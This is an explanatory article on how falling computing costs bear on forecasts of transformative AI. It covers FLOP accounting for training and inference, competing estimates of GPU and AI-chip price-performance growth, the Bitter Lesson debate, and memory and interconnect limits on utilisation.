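# How hardware progress affects when advanced AI arrives

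## Why would computing hardware affect when advanced AI arrives?

Today's AI systems are computer programs that learn their abilities by adjusting themselves to an enormous number of examples, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Chips do this arithmetic, and the price of a given amount of it has been falling for decades. Many forecasters have tried to use this trend to predict when advanced AI will arrive. The research group AI Impacts noted in 2017 that people often use it to estimate when the hardware for an artificial mind might become cheap.

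A forecast also needs to define what it is forecasting. A common target is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and suggested that AI would quite likely qualify if it could do, unaided, the tasks that earned over 50% of the world's total wages in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. Matching the effect of the industrial revolution is a high bar. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. Hardware matters to Karnofsky's test because a system that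 could do all this work but cost far more to run than the workers' wages would fail it.

### Training, running and the FLOP

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter. During training, an algorithm changes the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. Pretraining, the stage that gives a model its broad knowledge, uses billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. The model computes its reply to a request one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

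Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding, so the same unit measures both. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as 1.5 × 2.3. "Compute" is the amount of calculation a task uses, usually measured in FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine does each second. Many writers use the same abbreviation for FLOP and FLOP/s, as the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* warns. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or nearly a thousand trillion operations a second.

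How much compute a model needs follows from its size. A chapter of the same textbook, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, derives the usual rule of thumb for transformers, the network design behind most leading models. To process one token, the network does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Training needs more, because the algorithm must also work out how the error depends on each weight, and how it depends on each intermediate result, so that it can correct the earlier layers. Each of those calculations costs another 2 FLOP per parameter. The total is 6:

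training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The largest of Meta's Llama 3 models has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, which matches the figure on the course page *Scaling laws*. Inference takes 810 billion FLOP per token, so a thousand-token answer needs about as much arithmetic as an H800 can do in one second at full speed. The rule leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the others. In a large model, attention takes up most of the computation only when the text is longer than about 64,000 tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count in the calculation.

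A single H800 at full speed would need about 1,200 years to train that Llama model. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Denain and Wu assume that they reach 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining. At 25%, 20,000 chips would need about three months.

### From dollars to effective compute

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, after inflation. For AI chips it has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The amount of computation a chip does is its peak speed multiplied by its running time and by the share of peak speed it reaches, called utilisation. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 25% of peak, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the Llama run costs about $85 million. Across Denain and Wu's full range of rents ($1.50–3.00) and utilisation, the run costs from about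 $45 million to over $210 million, so any dollar figure for a training run is rough.

Two lines of bookkeeping connect money to AI:

training compute = dollars spent × compute per dollar

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs than in a base year to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute. The two models came out about a month apart, so the gap reflects a difference between the two developers and isn't a good measure of a month's progress.

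Suppose a developer spends $10 million in the base year, when a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP, so training compute is 10²⁴ FLOP. Some years later, the budget has doubled, a dollar buys three times as much compute, and software is five times as efficient. Training compute is now 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Effective compute, which accounts for the software gain, is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 times the starting figure.

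The factors multiply, so they are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which add. The compute behind leading language models, for example, has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth, close to its estimate of about 5-fold for training compute, though the match is partly luck because the periods differ somewhat. Measured in orders of magnitude, cheaper chips therefore supply only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and bigger budgets supply the rest. Hardware's share is smaller when software is included. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get roughly tenfold yearly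 growth in effective compute, and hardware supplies about a sixth of that growth in orders of magnitude.

The line for training compute is true by definition, but the line for effective compute is less certain because it assumes that a software improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some improvements help large models far more than small ones. If so, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline.

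### Three channels from hardware to AI

Developers can use more compute for larger training runs. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute, give them some confidence that a larger run will yield a better model. Budgets now limit the size of training runs more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of compute at about $500 million for a current frontier run and $1–10 billion for the next generation. If chips stopped getting cheaper, using ten times as much training compute would cost ten times as much money.

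Researchers also need compute for experiments. Before a final training run, they test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu combined an earlier estimate for OpenAI with the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over roughly the following year. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but the estimated share was below a quarter at all three, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual FLOP than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

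Looking only at final training runs can therefore give a misleading picture of the trend. GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but its development as a whole probably took more, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, because OpenAI's research compute budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Researchers also use experiments to find better algorithms, so hardware progress contributes to software progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) even models compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, partly for simplicity.

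Finally, developers need compute to run trained models, and more compute lets them run more copies or run each copy faster. A model is a file that a developer can copy perfectly, memory included. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes 2, so the compute used to train a model can run it on three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The 20,000 chips in the Llama example could in principle run some 600,000 copies at once, each producing ten tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because chips fall further below their peak speed in inference than in training. Ten tokens a second is about human reading speed, which was fast enough a few years ago. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains that this is now too slow, because models reason at length and work through long series of steps on their own.

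This channel would matter even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed AI job at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They ask readers to imagine almost anyone paying a few dollars for a run like the one that produced a proof of blowup in the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Chips account for only part of the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, which rose 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026.

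### Does compute set the date, or do ideas?

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay, makes the best-known case for the importance of compute to AI progress. It describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and a more general method that makes heavy use of computation overtakes it. The chess methods that beat the world champion, Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people play. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features.

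Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, but the cost of computation falls exponentially, so far more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Sutton gives no dates, but if the argument is right, anyone forecasting when a capability will arrive should look first at how much computation people can afford.

McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, took close to the opposite view. McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, thought that AI needed sufficient hardware but that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". McCarthy reported that most AI researchers believed human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive. McCarthy also thought that if a program needs a great deal of computation to match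 a person, its designers have not understood the task.

McCarthy and Sutton both wrote about Go, so it is a fair test of their views. McCarthy thought Go programs were weak in 2007 because they lacked a mechanism that people use, which is to divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact. About a decade later, programs won through large-scale search and self-play. According to Sutton, earlier efforts to exploit the special features of the game had proved irrelevant or worse. Sutton's view predicted the route better. McCarthy may still have been right about what a 1970s computer could do with a perfect program, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that. The question hardly matters for a forecast, which depends on the route people will actually take.

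Still, somebody had to work out how to make self-play succeed. Sutton partly concedes this when he writes that computation won once "a means was found to put it to good use". The roboticist Brooks makes this the main objection in *A Better Lesson*, a reply published about a week later. Image-recognition networks work well because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Training a network to learn that from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure, the training method and the data. Brooks argues that human ingenuity is as necessary as before, but is now applied at a different point in the process. Brooks also thought that slowing chip progress would undermine Sutton's argument, and cited computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year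 to twenty. But the price of AI computing has kept falling quickly, halving about every 1.7 years since 2023 by Epoch AI's figures.

Much of the disagreement is about how hardware and ideas combine, a question that AI Impacts' *Research topic* lists as important and mostly unstudied. Advanced AI may need both a certain amount of hardware and certain discoveries, with neither able to replace the other. In that case, it arrives once both are in place, and after the hardware is good enough, cheaper chips don't bring the date closer. Alternatively, more hardware may make up for worse software, within limits. In that case, AI arrives when the product of the two passes some threshold, and any gain in either brings the date closer. The effective compute measure assumes that hardware and software can substitute for each other in this way.

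The effect of chip prices alone may be modest. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI required 1,000 times today's effective compute. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use for chip price-performance, investment and algorithms, that would take a little under three years. If chips stopped getting cheaper tomorrow while the other two kept their pace, it would take about seven months longer. If investment stopped growing instead, the delay would be about 1.7 years.

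Even if McCarthy is right that missing ideas determine when advanced AI arrives, hardware still matters because it affects which ideas researchers can find. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, describes research ideas that succeeded because they suited the available hardware and software, not because they were better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that such lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. Those ideas then have to wait for suitable hardware.

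## How fast is computing getting cheaper, and how is that measured?

Moore's law, which people often use to explain cheaper computing, is about transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, proposed that the number of transistors per unit of chip area would double every year. He changed this to every two years in 1975 (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, 2011). Price-performance also depends on how fast the transistors switch, how designers arrange them and what the finished chip costs.

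Computing speed has sometimes grown faster than Moore's law and sometimes slower. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) found that it grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law from 1982 to 2001. Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors to fit more on a chip without using more power, a relationship called Dennard scaling. Then heat and power began to limit chips, and clock speeds stalled. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the speed of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, grew more slowly than Moore's law between 1998 and 2023.

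Graphics processing units (GPUs) have improved faster. They carry out many simple calculations at once, which suited video games and later neural networks. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and found that their peak speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, which is growth of 62% a year. Release prices also rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 41% a year.

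### What the answer depends on

A chip stores each number as a string of ones and zeros, called bits. Longer strings are more precise because they can represent more values, with 65,536 possible values for 16 bits and 16 for 4 bits. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and halving the length usually doubles the peak speed. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and shorter ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) still charts 32-bit speed, but notes that modern training typically uses faster formats. The choice of format can greatly change the measured rate of improvement. In a 2019 study by Bergal, listed by Epoch AI, GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years in 16-bit, and every 1.8 years in 16-bit arithmetic that fuses each multiplication with an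 addition.

Most researchers use peak speed, which they can read off a specification sheet. Chips rarely reach it, but if they always fell short by the same proportion, the measured growth rate would still be right. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) makes roughly that assumption. The assumption looks less safe now that the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than its computing capacity. The index behind that comparison also covers memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

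Price is equally hard to define. A chip has a launch price, a later market price, a production cost and an hourly rent, and these may not move together. AI Impacts estimated that renting computing power from a cloud provider in 2015 cost around a hundred times as much as getting it in other ways. Rents also respond to competition. Coyle and Hampton found that British cloud prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new suppliers entered the market, so that drop is weak evidence of progress in chip engineering. Chip prices leave out the servers, networking and electricity that buyers need.

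Researchers must also choose which chips to include. The best-value chip on sale may be one that few AI developers buy, and the fastest chip usually carries a premium. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, price-performance grew two to three percentage points a year more slowly for each year's fastest GPUs than for all GPUs. Adjusting for inflation matters less, and leaving it out lowers Epoch AI's recent estimate from 49% a year to 45%.

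### From pencil and paper to GPUs

Nordhaus built the longest careful series of computing costs, which covers 253 devices and begins with people calculating by hand. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. For early machines, Nordhaus mostly compared addition times. For computers from the 1940s on, he used formulas that also accounted for memory and the length of numbers, and for recent ones he used standard sets of programs for tasks such as chess and file compression. The cost included the price of the machine, spread over its life, and running expenses.

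Linking such different measures could let errors build up, so Nordhaus checked the linked series by comparing a computer directly with a person. On a test of 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, a 1.7 GHz Dell computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person. The linked series had given a ratio of 410 billion. The two figures are close for a comparison across a century and a half, although the check covers only simple arithmetic. Nordhaus warns of large errors in the data from before 1945.

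The cost of a calculation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, with almost all of the decline coming after the Second World War. Machines of the early twentieth century were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil. An abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four out of five events at a contest in Tokyo in 1946. Nordhaus used a statistical test to date the break in the trend to 1944, though nearby years fit almost as well.

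Growth was uneven after that. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which are noticeably smaller than ordinary percentages when growth is fast. Converted to ordinary percentages, his rates show that computing power per dollar grew by 57% a year from 1945 to 1955, 53% from 1955 to 1965, 44% from 1965 to 1975, and 24% from 1975 to 1985. It then grew by 110% a year until 1995 and by 84% a year until 2006. Nordhaus could not explain the slower growth between 1975 and 1985.

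Other long series showed similar trends, but the rate depended on the kind of operation. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several. In one, by Sandberg and Bostrom, general instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, while FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years to grow as much. For the most recent 25 years of data, AI Impacts estimated a tenfold gain roughly every four years, or 78% a year.

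In 2017 AI Impacts found that this pace had not continued. The cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold, or 15–26% a year. The estimate was based on the peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices of GPUs listed on Wikipedia, and on a history of prices and scores from Passmark, a benchmarking website. The Passmark data showed a tenfold gain every 12 years. Grace (2017) called the data "a real mess". Errors that hardly matter over a century can hide half an order of magnitude, which is all the progress one might expect in a few years. The new figures also didn't match the levels that older trends predicted, which suggested that the old and new series measured somewhat different things. Still, two quite different datasets both showed slow progress.

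In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, a growth rate of 33% a year. For the 26 models that researchers had used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch AI didn't treat this faster rate as the true pace of hardware progress. Laboratories may have started buying better GPUs, and the uncertainty range, 1.54 to 3.13 years, included the rate for all GPUs.

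This looks much faster than AI Impacts' estimate, but much of the gap comes from the choice of chips. AI Impacts looked for the cheapest computing available. When Epoch AI kept only the best-value GPUs of each month, price-performance took 2.95 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, which is almost within AI Impacts' range.

The measured rate also depends on the period. Coyle and Hampton split Epoch AI's dataset of 470 GPUs at 2015 and found that 32-bit price-performance grew by about 39% a year before then and 21% after. They chose the year mainly to space their periods evenly. Growth slowed far more for CPUs, from about 57% a year in 2000–2005 to 23% in the next decade and 3% in 2015–2022. Some of the GPU slowdown may come from measuring only general 32-bit speed. This measure misses the 16-bit circuits Nvidia added to its GPUs in 2016 and the special circuits for neural networks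 it added in 2017.

### What buyers have got since 2023

All of these studies count each model of chip once, whether it sold by the million or hardly at all. The sales-weighted series that Epoch AI published in 2026 measures what the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought. For each quarter, the formula is:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × bit width × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

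The symbol Σ means a sum over every type of chip. Speed is the peak number of operations per second, and bit width is the length of the numbers in bits. Multiplying the two stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second gets the same score as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Prices are in 2025 dollars.

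The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and run from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Over that time, the computing power bought by the average dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. The fitted trend is 49% growth a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Price-performance grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, because most spending went to one generation of Nvidia chips, the H100 and H200. Then buyers switched to the next generation, Blackwell, and price-performance roughly doubled in a year. Blackwell chips took 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, 60% by the second quarter of 2025 and 79% by the end of that year. Existing chips barely got cheaper. An H100 gave only about 25% more computing per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, because of a lower price and general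 inflation.

The 49% figure describes the three years it covers well, but it is an unreliable guide to the next ten because the data contain only one big change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Changes in who could buy which chip also affect the average. From spring 2024 to early 2025, about a tenth of spending went on the H20, a cut-down Nvidia chip for the Chinese market that gave about a third as much computing per dollar as an H100. When those sales largely ended, the average rose without any improvement in the technology. Companies seldom publish exact sales, so the Epoch AI figures for units sold are estimates, often with wide uncertainty.

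In this series, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar at the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times, and Nvidia's best chip, the GB300, offered 2.3 times. Much of Google's and Amazon's lead comes from how Epoch AI sets the prices. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so its price includes its large profit margin. Google and Amazon designed these chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. That price is the right one for working out what Google can afford to train, but it understates what a start-up would pay to rent the same chips, because the rent also includes Google's margin.

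### The P100, the GB300 and the precision question

Epoch AI illustrates the longer trend with two Nvidia chips. The GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its release in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, or growth of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the sales-weighted trend.

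The gain would look even bigger if it included the benefit of shorter number formats. The P100 belongs to Nvidia's first generation with 16-bit circuits, and the GB300 can work with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's method cancels out the ordinary benefit of that change. Counting raw operations, with each chip in its shortest format, would multiply the gain by another four, to about 800 times the speed and 150 times the performance per dollar. Performance per dollar would then have grown 74% a year instead of 49%. Over a decade, that would be about a 250-fold gain instead of a 54-fold gain.

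Multiplying speed by bit width may not fully correct for the advantage of lower-precision arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, a close relative of the GB300, runs about 3.1 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, rather than the expected two times. Its 4-bit score is therefore still about 1.6 times its 8-bit score after the adjustment. If Epoch AI's figure for the GB300 uses its 4-bit speed, the 37-fold gain would be closer to 24-fold for work that needs 8 bits.

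Developers can reduce the number of bits per number only a little further. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would reach the minimum of one bit. Even if a one-bit network worked well, it would normally run at most four times faster than a 4-bit one. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that the narrowing can continue, and they criticise "Huang's law" for relying on it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put GPU progress at 25-fold every five years, a doubling time of 1.08 years. They calculate that mixing formats from 16 bits down to 4, as the law does, makes progress look nearly twice as fast as it was.

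Much of the remaining gain came from specialisation. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network. The first version did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, compared with one for an ordinary core. Together with the earlier 16-bit circuits, tensor cores raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Designers have enlarged them since, but the switch from general to specialised circuits can be made only once.

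### Why the studies disagree

Converting the results for GPUs and AI chips into yearly growth makes them easier to compare.

| Source | Chips and period | Number format | Growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, about 2011–2017 | 32-bit, or a benchmark | 15–26% a year |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2015 onwards | 32-bit | 21% |
| Epoch AI | Best-value GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 26% |
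| Epoch AI | All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% |
| Epoch AI | GPUs used in machine learning, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 40% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% |
| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips, weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for bit width | 49% |

Estimated rates of improvement are higher when the measure is closer to what AI developers buy and use. General-purpose 32-bit speed on the cheapest GPUs improved slowly, while 16-bit speed on data-centre chips improved much faster. Adjusting for inflation would raise Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures by a few points.

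The measured growth rate also depends on how researchers treat tensor cores. Epoch AI found that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning hardware grew by 36% a year, counting the gain from tensor cores separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues included tensor cores in the same series, because buyers who train neural networks will use them, and found growth of 62% a year. Both methods are valid, but only a series that includes tensor cores describes the speed AI developers could get.

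*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave Epoch AI's estimate in October 2024, and the organisation's figure two years later was 49%. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress has sped up. The earlier estimate came out just before Blackwell chips began to sell in volume, and the later one includes the whole switch to them. A steady rate of around 40% a year would also fit both the 2022 study's uncertainty range for machine-learning GPUs, about 25% to 57%, and the sales-weighted series' range of 36% to 66%.

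A forecast can defensibly assume that computing per dollar grows by anywhere from 30% to 50% a year. Over ten years, those rates give 14 times and 58 times as much computing per dollar, a fourfold difference. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, mostly because of bigger budgets, and at that pace developers would make up the difference in around ten months. If budgets stopped growing and training compute rose only because of better prices, at 49% a year, it would take three and a half years. The exact rate therefore matters much more to someone who expects spending to stop growing soon.

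### Is the trend faster than exponential?

Some people think all of these estimates are far too low. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but a chart in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* shows the doubling time for computing per dollar shrinking over the twentieth century. A 2023 essay, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, extended the chart with a recent GPU and put the current doubling time at 0.93 years. On this curve, computing would become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times cheaper under ordinary exponential growth.

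The essay attributes the slower rates that other people find to the period they study. Each technology, such as vacuum tubes or GPUs, improves slowly at first, then speeds up and then levels off. Anyone who studies 15 years of GPUs, it argues, sees only one technology maturing and misses the next one, which will restore the faster trend.

Nagy and colleagues tested whether a single exponential fits six measures of information technology, including calculations per second and their cost, most of them going back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant growth rate for all six, but couldn't tell whether growth had sped up smoothly or had switched once from a slow exponential to a faster one. The single switch did better for five of the six measures on a standard score that penalises complicated formulas, but by too little to settle the question.

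Forecasts depend heavily on whether past progress is treated as smooth acceleration or as a single shift in the 1940s, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators. Smooth acceleration implies that doubling times keep getting shorter, and some versions predict infinite speed on a particular date, which is physically impossible. A single shift doesn't imply that doubling times will keep shrinking.

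The data from after the switch count against smooth acceleration. In Nordhaus's figures, someone who projected the previous decade's growth rate forward in 1955, 1965, 1975 or 1995 would have expected too much progress, and only in 1985 would they have expected too little. These figures don't support the essay's claim that anyone who used an exponential to forecast a decade ahead in the past century would have been consistently wrong, presumably by expecting too little. Most of the changes in growth rate are within the statistical noise. The large jump in 1985 is not, but the GPU data show no later jump of similar size.

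Readers of the essay raised other problems. One, a former chip designer, used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware to show that successive hundredfold improvements had taken 6, 9 and then 11 years. This points towards slowing, but it is weak evidence because AI Impacts had found the list dubious in 2015. Another reader objected to a table added to the essay to compare recent chips. It compared the H100's 8-bit speed, boosted by a feature that skips zeros, with a gaming GPU's general 16-bit and 32-bit speed. The mismatched formats make it hard to tell which chip is ahead or whether progress is speeding up.

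The author replied that prices can fall for economic reasons, such as mass production and thinner profit margins, even when chips improve slowly. That is true, and Nvidia's margins are wide enough to allow a large drop. But margins can shrink only so far, so this could produce a large one-time price drop but not a trend that keeps accelerating.

At the predicted doubling time of 0.93 years, the average dollar would have bought nearly eight times as much computing at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. By Epoch AI's figures, it bought 2.5 times as much. The measured doubling time was 1.7 years, and even the fast end of its uncertainty range, 1.4 years, is much slower than 0.93. A new kind of hardware could still bring a jump like the one in the 1940s, but a forecast that depends on such a jump needs some reason beyond the historical trend to think that the hardware is coming.

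## What else limits useful computing power, and how far can chips improve?

Most price-performance figures are based on peak arithmetic speed, which overstates how much useful work a chip does. A chip often has to wait for numbers to arrive from its memory or from another chip before it can multiply them. The wait depends partly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from or write to its memory each second. It also depends on the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, which has its own bandwidth and a latency, the delay before a message arrives. When memory or the interconnect is too slow for the job, utilisation falls.

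### The roofline rule

A simple rule gives the highest speed a job can reach on one chip:

achieved speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

FLOP per byte is how much arithmetic a job does for each byte it moves. On a graph against FLOP per byte, the limit on the job's speed slopes upwards and then goes flat, hence the name "roofline". An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 295 FLOP per byte. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), from a course at Argonne National Laboratory, calls this ratio the machine balance. A job that does less arithmetic per byte than this leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

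Generating text one token at a time uses only a small fraction of a chip's peak speed, because the chip must read every weight to produce each token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip does two FLOP with it, or one FLOP per byte. The H100 can read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it can do at most 3.35 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 0.3% of its peak. For the Llama model with 405 billion parameters, reading the weights takes 0.24 seconds per token, while the arithmetic takes less than a thousandth of a second.

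Developers get around this by batching, which means generating tokens for many users at once. The chip reads each weight once for the whole batch, so FLOP per byte rises with the number of users. About 300 users would keep an H100 fully busy if it only had to read weights, but it takes more because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works through an example with a batch of 64 on an H20, the cut-down Nvidia chip for China. The batch does only 11 FLOP per byte, while the H20 has a machine balance of 74, so even when the chip uses 80% of its memory bandwidth, it uses only 12% of its arithmetic speed.

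Models that use only some of their weights for each token need even larger batches. Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them per token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By the same reasoning, Beam would need a batch of roughly 6,000 tokens to keep an H100 busy.

The rule also changes which chips look like good value. An H20 provides about a third as much computing per dollar as an H100, but at least four times as much memory bandwidth per unit of computing. A dollar spent on H20s therefore buys more bandwidth, which is what text generation needs.

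Training is different because it processes many tokens in parallel. Suppose each chip handles 16,000 tokens at a time and the model's weight matrices are 8,000 by 8,000. The multiplication then does about 3,200 FLOP per byte, more than ten times what an H100 needs, so memory bandwidth isn't the limit.

### Why large training runs still fall short

Training runs fall far short of chips' official peak speed, partly because that peak is optimistic. H100s usually reach only 80–85% of it, according to *How To Scale Your Model*. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the official peak assumes a clock speed the chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot.

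Most of the remaining loss comes from spreading the work over many chips. In the textbook's example, two Google chips sharing one multiplication need to do about 4,400 FLOP for each byte they send each other to avoid waiting for data, compared with 240 for each byte they read from memory. Links between servers are slower than links within one, and *Piper* (2026) measured a sharp drop in bandwidth when messages left a single server. Chips also sit idle while they wait for others to finish an earlier stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which this takes up 15–25% of the time.

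That guide recommends aiming for utilisation above 40%. Reflection got 21% when it pretrained Beam on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% after counting restarts. Such figures are comparable only if they are calculated against the same peak speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures training in 4-bit arithmetic against the chip's 16-bit peak, so utilisation can exceed 100%.

Data movement becomes a bigger problem as training runs grow. To finish a larger run in the same time, a developer must use more chips, and each chip gets a smaller piece of the calculation. Arithmetic grows with the volume of a piece and data movement with its surface, so smaller pieces involve less arithmetic per byte moved. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled three-month runs on H100-era hardware. Utilisation began to fall significantly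 above about 10²⁸ FLOP, which was 100 times the largest run at the time and about three years away at the prevailing growth rate. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, a three-month run became impossible, because batches and network layers must be processed in sequence and the delays alone would use up the time.

Better interconnects could raise the ceiling by an estimated factor of 100 at most. Going further would take much larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, and nobody knows how well models would learn with either change. The estimate leaves out some data movement, so the real limits may be lower.

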